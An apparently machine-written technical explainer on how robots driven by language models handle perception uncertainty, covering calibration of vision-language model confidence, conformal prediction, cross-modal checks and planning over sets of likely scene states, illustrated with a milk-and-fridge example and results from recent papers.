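# Perception Uncertainty and Cross-Modal Consistency Checks in Robots Driven by Language Models

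## How a robot run by a language model sees, plans and acts

A robot run by a language model takes an instruction in everyday words, such as "put away the groceries", and uses a large pretrained model to choose the steps. Earlier robots mostly worked from fixed commands, using vision software built for one job and hand-written planners. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from a closed architecture to an open one, which takes in free-form language, many kinds of sensor data and outside knowledge. The robot now learns what is in the room from a general model that answers questions about photographs and sometimes gets them wrong.

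Perception uncertainty is doubt about what is in the scene, such as whether a shelf is clear, whether a door is open, or whether the cup is in the gripper or just behind it. Engineers can design the robot to account for that doubt when it plans, or to compare each proposed step with the sensor evidence before it moves. A cross-modal consistency check is a comparison that uses more than one modality, or kind of input, such as camera images, depth, touch, joint positions, sound or text.

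### One instruction, start to finish

Suppose the robot stands at an open fridge with a carton of milk in its gripper. It sends a camera image and a question, such as "Is the top shelf clear?", to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The answer becomes a scene fact, a statement about the scene that is either true or false. Research papers call this a predicate or a fluent and write it in a form like clear(top-shelf).

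Next, the planner combines the scene facts with the goal and picks a subgoal, which is one step of a plan, such as "put the milk on the top shelf". The planner may be the language model or a symbolic program working alongside it. Every subgoal has preconditions, the scene facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out. In this example, the milk must be in the gripper and the shelf must have room. A low-level skill, which is a control routine for reaching and placing, turns the subgoal into motor commands. The arm moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle starts again.

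Liu and colleagues describe the same loop as a chain of representations. The task, the memory and the raw observation lead to a structured world state, then to internal reasoning, a plan, an executable action, a new state of the robot and a new state of the physical room, which supplies the next observation. Each step discards some information. A symbolic planner that receives clear(top-shelf) doesn't receive the pixels that fact was derived from, so it can't detect the dark shape at the back of the shelf. Mistakes can also persist after the image that caused them is gone, because many systems keep a recorded fact about the scene until an action changes it or the camera sees that spot again.

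Much of the evidence on these systems comes from simulators that leave out part of the loop of seeing, planning and acting. Some don't simulate the arm's movement and go directly to the state that a successful movement would have produced. Their success rates measure seeing and planning, and reflect few of the errors that a real gripper adds. When control is included, it can cause a noticeable share of failures. *RoboAgent* (2026) attributes about 17% of its failures on a set of simulated household tasks to low-level control, and some of those possibly to quirks of the simulator.

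### Who writes the plan

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning from images, names two common ways to divide the work. In VLM-as-planner, the model receives the image, the goal and a list of available actions, and writes the next action or the whole plan. In VLM-as-grounder, the model answers yes-no questions about scene facts, and a classical symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the state those answers describe to the goal.

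The ViPlan grounder first fills in every possible scene fact for the first image. Before each action, it asks the VLM whether the preconditions hold, and afterwards whether the expected effects have appeared. A template turns the fact (holding bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" If any answer differs from the symbolic model's prediction, the system fills in the facts again and makes a new plan.

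Each design did better on one kind of task. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange coloured blocks in full view of the camera, the grounders solved 46% of tasks and the direct planners 9%. In simulated household tasks, the grounders solved 5% and the direct planners 34%. Merler and colleagues then ran one model as a direct planner on blank images. Its success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household tasks, so much of its household score came from prior knowledge of what homes are usually like. Because a plan can succeed without visual input, a high success rate is weak evidence that a robot's perception works.

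The grounders' performance collapsed for a different reason. One household episode can need up to 120 separate readings of scene facts, and a single wrong value can make it fail. If each reading were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in only about 30% of episodes (0.99 to the power 120). In practice, even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time on facts such as whether an object was open or within reach. When the VLM marked a true precondition as false, the symbolic planner reached a dead end, and when it marked a false one as true, the robot kept attempting an action it could not perform.

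Symbolic planning can still work well for household tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) also feed scene facts into a symbolic model of the task, and their system solved between 90.3% and 99.5% of tasks in two other household simulators. VLMs from the same family solved between 1.5% and 62.5% when they chose actions directly. The simulators and models differ from ViPlan's, so the comparison with ViPlan is not controlled, but the way the robot gathers facts also differs, and it seems to matter at least as much as what produces the plan. Their robot collects only the facts that the goal requires, and it finds them by opening containers, taking several viewpoints, and sometimes picking up an object to test where it is.

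Explicit scene facts also make failures easier to trace. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (2026) points out that when a VLM writes the plan directly, a bad plan gives little indication of whether perception, state estimation or search went wrong. Liu and colleagues note that vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements, may not expose a world state or a plan at all. In that case, an outside check can examine only the movement.

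### The milk and the two shelves

The cost of a hasty scene fact is easiest to see in an example from Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*. The robot must put the milk away. A bag partly blocks the view of the fridge. The VLM's internal probabilities put "top shelf clear" at 0.60 and "bottom shelf clear" at 0.95. (The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.)

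These probabilities exist because a VLM computes a score for every word it might produce next. Azran and Keren take the probability of "Yes" and the probability of "No" and rescale them so that they sum to one:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gave 0.54 to "Yes", 0.36 to "No" and the rest to other words, the result would be 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. The usual pipeline discards this number and keeps only the output word, which is "Yes" for both shelves, so the planner receives two identical facts.

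The difference between the shelves has been lost. Taken at face value, the numbers give a 40% chance that something is on the top shelf and a 5% chance for the bottom one, so the top shelf is eight times as likely to be blocked. Without that information, a planner that prefers short, easy movements will choose the top shelf, because the bottom one in the example is harder to reach. The planning is sound but starts from the wrong state, so the arm hits an object the camera couldn't see and knocks a glass jar to the floor.

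The 0.60 is only useful if answers given with that confidence are right about six times in ten. This property is called calibration, and raw model scores often lack it. Some questions should also get no score at all. If the fridge door is closed, the image contains no evidence about either shelf, and Azran and Keren let the perception model return an empty value for such facts. This differs from a score of 0.5 for a shelf in plain view, where the image contains evidence but the model favors neither answer.

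Azran and Keren compared planning from the single most likely state with planning from a small set of likely states, using GPT-4.1 for perception. Planning from the set raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% on a photorealistic version of Blocksworld, and from 70.7% to 80.0% on a task of sorting groceries between tables. The probabilities discarded in single-state planning therefore carried usable information, although about two thirds of the Blocksworld plans still failed when the set was used.

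### Four ways to get the shelf wrong

The top shelf can fool the robot in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Sensor noise damages the image before any model processes it. *E-VLA* (Zhai et al., 2026) explains that because an ordinary camera collects light over a short exposure, its images are grainy in dim light and smeared during fast motion. This damage then passes through the visual encoder and affects the robot's behaviour. The effect on success rates depends on the task. *StableVLA* (2026) reports results for a VLA on simulated manipulation tasks with artificial noise added to the images. On long tasks, success fell from 93.2% with clean images to 59.2%, 28.8% and 3.4% at the three highest severity levels, in increasing order of noise. On tasks that test the handling of different objects, it fell only from 96.0% to 83.0% at the worst level.

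Occlusion can hide what the robot needs to see even when the image is sharp. If a bag blocks the view of the back of a shelf, a better camera in the same place won't help, so the robot has to move itself or the bag. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) states that vision-language models fail systematically under occlusion and from poor viewpoints, and that they provide no calibrated signal of uncertainty when they fail.

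The model can also misread an image that contains the evidence it needs. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a book-sorting robot with a hardback near its gripper. From the camera's angle, the robot can look as if it is already holding the book, and a system that accepts only yes-or-no answers may skip picking it up. *UniPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots, failed in about 16% of cases. In 7.49% of all cases, the VLM had identified the right objects but misjudged their state, and in another 3.69% it had missed an object or misjudged how two objects were related.

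Estimates of how much perception contributes to failures vary widely. RoboAgent attributes about half of its failures on those household tasks to visual grounding. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can steer a simulated human body, reports a figure of 23% for cases where the model failed to acknowledge a target that was in view. It finds that models misjudging the position of their own body is a larger problem. Some of the targets in that 23% may have been hard to see, because the benchmark counts a target as in view once it covers 100 pixels, equal to a 10-by-10 patch in a 512-by-512 frame.

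The remaining source of error is the planner, which can receive a correct reading and act against it. For example, the VLM may report that the top shelf is full, and the plan still puts the milk there. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in navigation. The seven models they tested named the obstacle correctly but failed the route in between 9.7% and 23.3% of runs. They are rightly cautious about the cause, since a model can name a barrier correctly and still misjudge how far away it is, which would be a perception error.

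Albinhassan and colleagues offer cleaner evidence because they held the scene facts fixed and changed only the planning. In ALFWorld, the harder of their two simulators, their largest model solved 15.4% of tasks when it wrote the plan freely. Restricting it to actions whose preconditions held raised this to 32.3%, and letting it search ahead as well raised it to 95.5%. The facts were evidently good enough for nearly every task, so the planner caused most of the failures when the model wrote freely. In VirtualHome, the easier simulator, the restriction alone raised success from 61.0% to 98.5%. Blocking impossible steps can therefore be enough for a short task, but in a longer one the robot may still take a series of possible steps that never reach the goal.

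### Passing doubt forward, or checking the plan

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates perception uncertainty, which is doubt about what the robot has seen, from decision uncertainty, which is doubt about what to do given what it has seen. Noise, occlusion and misreading are perception problems, while a planner ignoring good evidence is a decision problem. The distinction helps show which kind of problem each remedy can address.

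Passing uncertainty forward means giving the planner the 0.60 and the 0.95, or something computed from them. The planner can then choose the bottom shelf, or look at the top one from another angle first. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a mobile robot that works this way. A VLM estimates the likely states of the scene, and the planner can schedule actions just to gather information. In the book-sorting case, keeping both possibilities open allows a plan that works whether or not the robot is holding the hardback. But the method depends on the perception model reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If the blocked top shelf had received 0.97, the planner would have had good reason to use it. The method also helps little if the planner ignores the information it receives.

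An output check tests what the planner proposes without changing the planner. A component takes the subgoal "put the milk on the top shelf", works out what must be true of the scene, and compares that with the evidence before the arm moves. This can catch a planner that has ignored a correct reading, but whether it catches a wrong reading depends on where the evidence comes from. ViPlan's precondition questions are a simple check of this kind, but they go to the same VLM that supplied the scene facts, with its settings fixed so that the same input should produce the same output. If the VLM wrongly answered that the top shelf was clear, and nothing has moved since the first image, asking again should produce the same wrong answer. A depth camera that measures an obstacle 20 centimetres into the shelf could contradict it.

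## Turning a perception model's scores into usable confidence

A planner that weighs the top shelf at 0.60, or a checker that blocks a subgoal when confidence is below some limit, needs that confidence to be calibrated. Perception models can produce confidence scores in several ways, none of which guarantees calibration.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier, or a detector that labels objects, computes a raw score called a logit for each label on its list. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so an object on the counter might get mug 0.55, bowl 0.35 and can 0.10. If the object is a candle and the list has no such label, softmax still divides the full total among mug, bowl and can.

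The yes-no formula, p_yes / (p_yes + p_no), also hides the total probability of the two words. The top shelf's 0.60 came from a p_yes of 0.54 and a p_no of 0.36, but 0.06 and 0.04 would also give 0.60, with 90% of the probability on other words. That usually means the model misinterpreted the prompt, so it's worth recording p_yes + p_no as well as the ratio.

When a provider doesn't expose token probabilities, the simplest substitute is to ask the model how sure it is, but language models tend to overstate their confidence. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that got the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica wrong and then claimed to be "100% confident". Where token probabilities are available, they can make a stated score finer-grained. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors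 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write a decimal beginning with "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 9 stands for 0.95. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to the digit 9 and 0.3 to the digit 6 gets a score of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.86.

Engineers can also ask the model the same question several times and use the share of "Yes" answers as the confidence in "Yes". If eight of ten answers are "Yes", the confidence is 0.8. The answers must be able to vary, so either the model must pick its words at random according to their probabilities, or the questions must differ in wording. For a one-word answer, plain repetition only estimates the yes-no probability that the tokens already provide, using ten queries instead of one. Rewording the question, or letting the model reason before it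 answers, can reveal uncertainty that a single reading misses. But *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistent answers needn't be correct, and points to earlier work that compared different models because they often make different mistakes. If a bag hides the back of the shelf, all ten answers rely on the same incomplete image, however the question is worded.

Studies disagree about which of these numbers is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one comparison that favoured stated confidence, another that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third in which agreement among answers beat stated confidence. It also finds that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide for a particular robot, and testing on that robot's own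 questions is safer.

### When the image can't answer

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* gives a reason to doubt that a VLM asked about the contents of a closed fridge will split its probability evenly between "true" and "false". VLMs learn mostly from questions whose answers are in the picture, so there's no basis for expecting a calibrated answer about something out of view. The paper's system therefore offers a third reply, "null". If null is more probable than both "true" and "false", the software records 0.5. Otherwise it drops null and rescales the other two.

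Under this rule, a small change in the null score can cause a large change in the recorded confidence. Suppose the model gives 0.41 to true, 0.09 to false and 0.40 to null. Because null scores just below true, the fact enters the plan at 0.41 / 0.50, or 0.82. If null had scored 0.42, the same fact would have entered at 0.50. Recording 0.5 also loses the distinction between a hidden shelf and an ambiguous one, which Azran and Keren's empty value preserves.

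A model may not use the third reply even when it's offered. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,636 questions that a household robot should decline to answer. In one example, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that has never entered the bathroom replies that it's dry. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79% of the questions it should have declined, while people declined 91.17%.

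Much of that gap comes from ambiguous wording. The same model declined only 4.40% of questions such as what was on "the white cabinet" when several were in view. It declined 86.30% of questions when the recording lacked the information, against 99.10% for people. The questions closest to the shut fridge required a physical action, such as opening a box to see what was inside. The model declined 60.90% of these, against 98.74% for people. These figures are recall, the share of unanswerable questions declined, so they don't show how often the model also refused questions it could have answered. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

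Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, kept a simulated room fixed, used an object to block the camera's view of a target to varying degrees, and measured the fraction of the target's pixels that remained visible. When less than 5% were visible, they treated the target as hidden and "Cannot determine" as the right answer to questions about its position, distance or size. Across eight VLMs, the rate of declining to answer rose only weakly and unevenly as the target disappeared. Structured prompts improved the results on unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on answerable ones.

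A "cannot tell" reply is also little help when an image misleads without hiding anything. Zhang and colleagues moved the camera so that the smaller of two similar objects looked larger. The models made this mistake more often as the illusion grew stronger. Adding a second viewpoint helped much more than adding depth information to the misleading view.

### Measuring calibration

In symbols, a model is calibrated if

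P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1,

where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can test this at every exact value, since few answers will share a confidence of 0.873. Engineers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

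ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |confidence_k − accuracy_k|

Suppose a robot answers 100 questions about shelves and someone then checks every answer. Sixty answers had a confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those were right, an accuracy of 0.75. Forty had a confidence of 0.60, and 22 were right, an accuracy of 0.55. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

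A score can have a low ECE and still be useless. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always outputs the overall success rate. In the shelf example that model would output 0.67 every time, which would not help the planner choose between shelves. Researchers therefore report other measures too. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where y is the outcome. It penalises both poor calibration and scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures only the separation, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. A planner needs only a good ranking to pick the safer of two shelves, but it needs accurate values to weigh the risk of a broken jar against a longer reach.

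Confidence scores that are good on average may still reveal little about a particular image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trained VLMs to state better confidence scores and cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 on thirteen benchmarks. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) then examined one of these models, which writes out what it sees and how it reasons before stating its confidence in each. The paper varied parts of that text and measured how much the distribution of scores changed. The distribution for visual confidence barely changed in about 64–73% of cases with the original model and in 70–79% after the calibration training. The scores had become more accurate on average but depended even less on the written analysis. They may still have depended on the image, which the model can use directly, but an engineer shouldn't assume that a written remark about a dark shape on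 the shelf will lower the confidence score that follows it.

### Correcting the score

Platt scaling corrects a confidence with two numbers, a and b:

p' = sigmoid(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and sigmoid(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns the result back into a probability. Setting a = 0.5 and b = 0 halves the logarithm, which takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Similarly, 0.60 becomes 0.55. These are the corrections needed for the 100 shelf questions.

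An a below 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and an a above 1 moves it away. A nonzero b shifts all of them up or down. Engineers fit a and b on answers they know to be right or wrong, from images outside the model's training data, by minimising the negative log-likelihood. This loss is much larger for confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.4 for one at 0.75. The names and details vary between papers. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call the two-number formula temperature scaling, though that name often refers to the version without b. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the sigmoid to a · p + b, without taking the logit first.

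With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the top shelf's score in the milk example falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and the bottom shelf's falls from 0.95 to 0.81. The top shelf is now 2.4 times as likely to be blocked as the bottom one, down from eight times with the raw scores. The bottom shelf is still safer, but a planner that also penalizes awkward reaches might now choose the top one.

Platt scaling never changes the order of the scores as long as a is positive. If the shelf with the hidden jar got 0.97 and a clear shelf got 0.90, the shelf with the jar will still score higher after any such correction. The formula can also shift the neutral value for things out of view, because it turns 0.5 into sigmoid(b), so the software should skip those entries. A correction fitted in one setting may not carry over to another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested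 language models that reason in text and measured ECE for confidence based on repeated answers. After calibration training, ECE was 9.67% on familiar kinds of question and 18.19% on unfamiliar ones.

### From a score to a set of answers

Split conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, which contains the right answer at a rate the engineer chooses. It needs labelled images not used in training and a score for how badly a label fits an image. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) gives a common score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the label. The following steps use 19 images and an accepted error rate α of 10%.

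1. For each of the 19 images, compute the score of the true label. A mug that the model called a mug with confidence 0.80 scores 0.20.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to a whole number. Here 20 × 0.90 is 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new image, keep every label that scores 0.70 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives mug 0.55, bowl 0.35 and can 0.10, the set is {mug, bowl}.

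The extra one in n + 1 counts the new image. The score of its true label is still unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of those places it is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the right label 90% of the time. Eight images would be too few, because 9 × 0.90 rounds up to 9 and there is no ninth score to use as the threshold. The method would then have to keep every label.

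The same procedure works for scene facts. If calibration on yes-no questions also gave a threshold of 0.70, the procedure would keep both "clear" and "not clear" for the top shelf, which scored 0.60, but only "clear" for the bottom shelf, which scored 0.95. Some robots apply the procedure to candidate plans and ask for help when more than one remains.

The guarantee holds even if the perception model is poor or uncalibrated, though a poor model produces large sets. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes the trade-off for robots, in which larger sets make the robot more cautious and less decisive. The guarantee does require exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as the data's joint probability staying the same however the examples are reordered. Photographs drawn at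 random from one kitchen meet this condition if the new image comes from the same draw. If the photographs come from last month's kitchen and the new image comes from a different one, the condition fails and the 90% is no longer guaranteed. Nineteen consecutive video frames of the same mug are a bad calibration set for a similar reason, since they amount to little more than one example.

Even when the robot works in the kitchen it was calibrated for, 90% coverage is an average over images, and the chance of covering the true label can be higher or lower for a particular image. If four fifths of the objects are mugs, which the sets cover 97.5% of the time, and one fifth are clear glasses, which they cover 60% of the time, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets miss the correct label for 40% of the glasses. The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 images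 and no tied scores, about one calibration set in twelve yields a threshold whose long-run coverage is below 80%. With hundreds of images, this is much rarer. Coverage of single labels also doesn't guarantee coverage of a whole scene, because a belief set that holds 90% of the model's probability contains the true state 90% of the time only if those probabilities are themselves calibrated.

### Confidence in a movement

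"The top shelf is clear" is either true or false when the camera takes the picture, so a person can check it by looking at the shelf. A VLA supplies no probability for that statement. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, describes each movement with seven tokens, one for each dimension of motion, such as a wrist rotation or the opening of the gripper. Each token has a probability, and a high one means roughly that the movement matches what demonstrators did in similar views. The model could therefore give a high probability to reaching for the top shelf even when a jar is in the way. A low probability can be harmless. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm travels. A model trained on their demonstrations would be unsure about the gripper, but this would not affect whether the task succeeded.

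Zollo and Zemel tested whether these probabilities nevertheless predict success. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot moved and compared that average with the outcome of the whole task. They tested four VLAs, plus compressed versions of OpenVLA, on sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for handling objects. Across 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 trials each, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046 to 0.381.

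| Model and LIBERO task set | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 53.2% | 0.381 |

Of the four models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. UniVLA failed in only 2.8% of the Spatial trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its calibration error there, and the rest must come from underconfidence. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever confidence fell below a fixed limit could interrupt many trials that would have succeeded.

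Calibration can also change during a task. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through its tasks and then levelled off or worsened. In a failed trial, the model could still assign a high probability to its next movement after success had become impossible, because each probability concerns the next movement and not the final result.

One remedy for poor calibration averaged the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot followed the original. On the Spatial tasks, this cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053, but MolmoAct's rose slightly, from 0.113 to 0.114. The average includes confidence in movements that the robot never makes. On the Spatial tasks, only 13.4% of the first movements under a rewording matched the original in all six dimensions other than the gripper, although most of the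 differences were small. The other remedy fitted a separate Platt correction for each dimension of motion, because calibration error differed between dimensions by up to a factor of two. This worked better than a single correction for all dimensions, and lowered ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that OpenVLA's average raw probability was about as good as guessing at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.48 on the long LIBERO tasks. They then trained a small network to predict success from the sequence of those probabilities over time. Training pulls each step's estimate towards the next step's, and the last estimate towards the actual outcome. AUROC rose to 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on new ones, so the probabilities contained information about success that averaging had discarded. With a different VLA on a real robot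 arm, the same method reached only 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.57 on new ones.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrained the VLA itself. It paired moments from similar points in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and trained OpenVLA to be more confident in the successful ones by a margin of 0.2. On 100 test set-ups from the long LIBERO tasks, AUROC for spotting failures rose from 0.4485 to 0.7392. The study didn't test calibration, so this shows only that the scores ranked attempts better. The average success rate over three training runs fell from 58% to 55%, possibly because the training also altered which movements the model chose. A simple linear classifier that read the original model's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.6436, and the test was too small to establish that retraining was better. The classifier doesn't change the robot's movements, so the success rate stays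 at 58%.

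## Planning over several possible states of the scene

A symbolic planner needs a complete state of the scene, in which every fact is either true or false. The perception model supplies only a separate confidence for each fact. Three facts allow eight states, and thirty allow more than a billion. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so the planner can prepare for several likely states instead of only one.

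### From single facts to whole scenes

Suppose the kitchen robot's VLM gives 0.90 to "the fridge door is open", alongside 0.60 for a clear top shelf and 0.95 for a clear bottom shelf. The simplest belief multiplies one number per fact. That number is the confidence p_f if the fact is true in the state, and 1 − p_f if it is false:

b(s) = ∏ p_f (facts true in s) × ∏ (1 − p_f) (facts false in s)

The state with both shelves clear and the door open gets 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.513.

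| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Door | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | open | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| blocked | clear | open | 0.342 | 0.855 |
| clear | clear | closed | 0.057 | 0.912 |
| blocked | clear | closed | 0.038 | 0.950 |
| clear | blocked | open | 0.027 | 0.977 |
| blocked | blocked | open | 0.018 | 0.995 |
| clear | blocked | closed | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| blocked | blocked | closed | 0.002 | 1.000 |

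Each of the three facts is more likely true than false, but there is still a 48.7% chance that at least one is false. Multiplying their probabilities also assumes that the facts are independent, so a mistake about the door would not change the probability of a mistake about the shelves. That assumption is doubtful here, because a camera that can see the shelves is probably looking through an open door.

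Some combinations of facts are impossible, and the belief should assign them zero probability. Suppose the VLM assigns 0.70 to "the milk is on the counter" and 0.40 to "the milk is in the gripper", and exactly one of these must be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.42 for the counter alone, 0.12 for the gripper alone, 0.28 for both and 0.18 for neither. The software removes "both" and "neither" and divides the other two by their sum, 0.54, which gives 0.78 for the counter and 0.22 for the gripper.

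A planning program can often find such rules by itself. Azran and Keren ran Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, on the formal description of each task. It found groups of facts of which at most one can be true, such as the possible locations of a grocery item. It found no useful groups for the ALFWorld household simulator, so Azran and Keren wrote those rules by hand. Some obvious candidates were false, because a pan in that simulator can sit on several stove burners at once.

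Dividing each state's probability by the remaining total is hard when the rules overlap, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all allowed states. Software can skip the division, which keeps the states in the same order but understates their probabilities. If it then selects states until their probabilities add up to a target, the set may be larger than necessary but never too small. If all the undivided probabilities add up to less than the target, such as 0.54 when the target is 0.90, the software runs out of states before reaching the target and has to report the problem.

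### Adding a second view

When the robot moves and takes another picture, it can combine the new reading with the old belief. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, which Azran and Keren wrote with Michael Navat, introduces a system called RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning) that does this by adding log-odds:

logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + logit(new reading)

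Suppose the top shelf scores 0.60 from the first position and 0.80 from the second. The log-odds are 0.405 and 1.386, which add up to 1.792, and the sigmoid function converts this sum to a probability of 0.857. Multiplying plain odds is easier and gives the same result, since 1.5 to 1 times 4 to 1 is 6 to 1, or a probability of 6/7. This update raises the probability of the most likely kitchen state from 0.513 to 0.733.

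A second reading of 0.20 would instead lower the belief to 0.273. A reading of 0.50 has log-odds of zero and leaves the belief unchanged, which is why RoVLaP records 0.50 when the VLM can't determine the answer. Adding the log-odds is only correct if the second view provides new evidence, because adding readings from two nearly identical pictures would count the same evidence twice.

### The smallest set that is likely enough

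Planning for all eight kitchen states would waste effort on some very unlikely ones. Azran and Keren define a minimal belief set as the smallest group of the most likely allowed states whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, θ. For θ = 0.90, the kitchen set contains the states in the first three rows of the table, whose probabilities add up to 0.912.

With thirty facts, nobody can list every state and sort them. The search builds the set by flipping one fact at a time:

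1. Give each fact its likelier value. This produces the likeliest state, at 0.513.
2. Flip each fact in turn. The three new states have probabilities of 0.342, 0.057 and 0.027, and they go into a queue.
3. Take the likeliest state from the queue, which brings the total to 0.855. Flipping its facts adds states at 0.038 and 0.018.
4. Take the state at 0.057. The total passes 0.90 and the search stops.

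If a state breaks a rule, the search leaves it out of the set but still flips its facts, because doing so may lead to an allowed state. Every state can be reached from the first one by flips that each replace a value with a less likely one. The probability never rises along such a path, so the search cannot miss a more likely state.

The number of states to examine can grow exponentially when many are impossible, but in Azran and Keren's tests the median number examined stayed below 160, even at θ = 0.99. With a 10-second limit, listing every state worked for at most 24 facts, while the search handled up to 34 at θ = 0.99 and 45 at θ = 0.90.

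A simpler way to keep several states is to leave every doubtful fact undecided and include both of its values. In the kitchen example, reaching 0.90 this way means leaving the facts about both the top shelf and the door undecided, which gives four states instead of three. Each additional undecided fact doubles the set, so the difference grows quickly. In the grocery-sorting task, sets built this way averaged 1,139 states at θ = 0.90, compared with 27 for the minimal belief set, and they contained the true state less often.

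### One plan for every state in the set

Conformant planning looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set, without relying on any new observation. For the three most likely kitchen states, the robot can open the fridge door and put the milk on the bottom shelf. This plan works whether or not the top shelf is clear. It also works if the door is already open, as long as trying to open it does no harm.

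That condition depends on how engineers describe the actions. In RoVLaP's model of the household, the robot can try to grasp an object that is out of reach, but the attempt has no effect. In one task, the robot must bring a bowl to the sink, but the bowl may be inside a closed cabinet. RoVLaP opens the cabinet and then fetches the bowl, a plan that works whether or not the bowl is inside. A system that assumes the bowl is within reach tries to grasp it directly and fails.

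Sometimes no single plan works for the whole set. If θ is 0.97, the kitchen set grows to five states. In two of them only the bottom shelf is clear, and in another only the top one is, so neither shelf is safe in all five. RoVLaP and the planner by Azran and Keren then search for the largest set that still has a plan. Here that set is the first four states, which all have a clear bottom shelf. Their probabilities add up to 0.95, the original confidence that the bottom shelf is clear.

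This total can serve as a confidence score for the plan. Azran and Keren grouped their block-stacking tasks by number of objects and distance to the goal, and found a correlation of 0.866 between the average total in each group and the group's success rate. This shows that the score can distinguish easy groups of tasks from hard ones, but not that it can predict whether a single plan will succeed.

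### RoVLaP in simulated homes

RoVLaP updates its belief after each action. It makes a new plan if the states it planned for have lost too much probability, if the next action would be impossible in one of the currently likely states, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal. One odd reading usually isn't enough to trigger a new plan, which is important because a VLM's answers can change sharply from one image to the next.

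Azran, Navat and Keren tested it on the household part of ViPlan. They removed the hidden information that the original benchmark gave the grounders, so the robot no longer had the positions of objects outside its view. All three systems used GPT-4.1.

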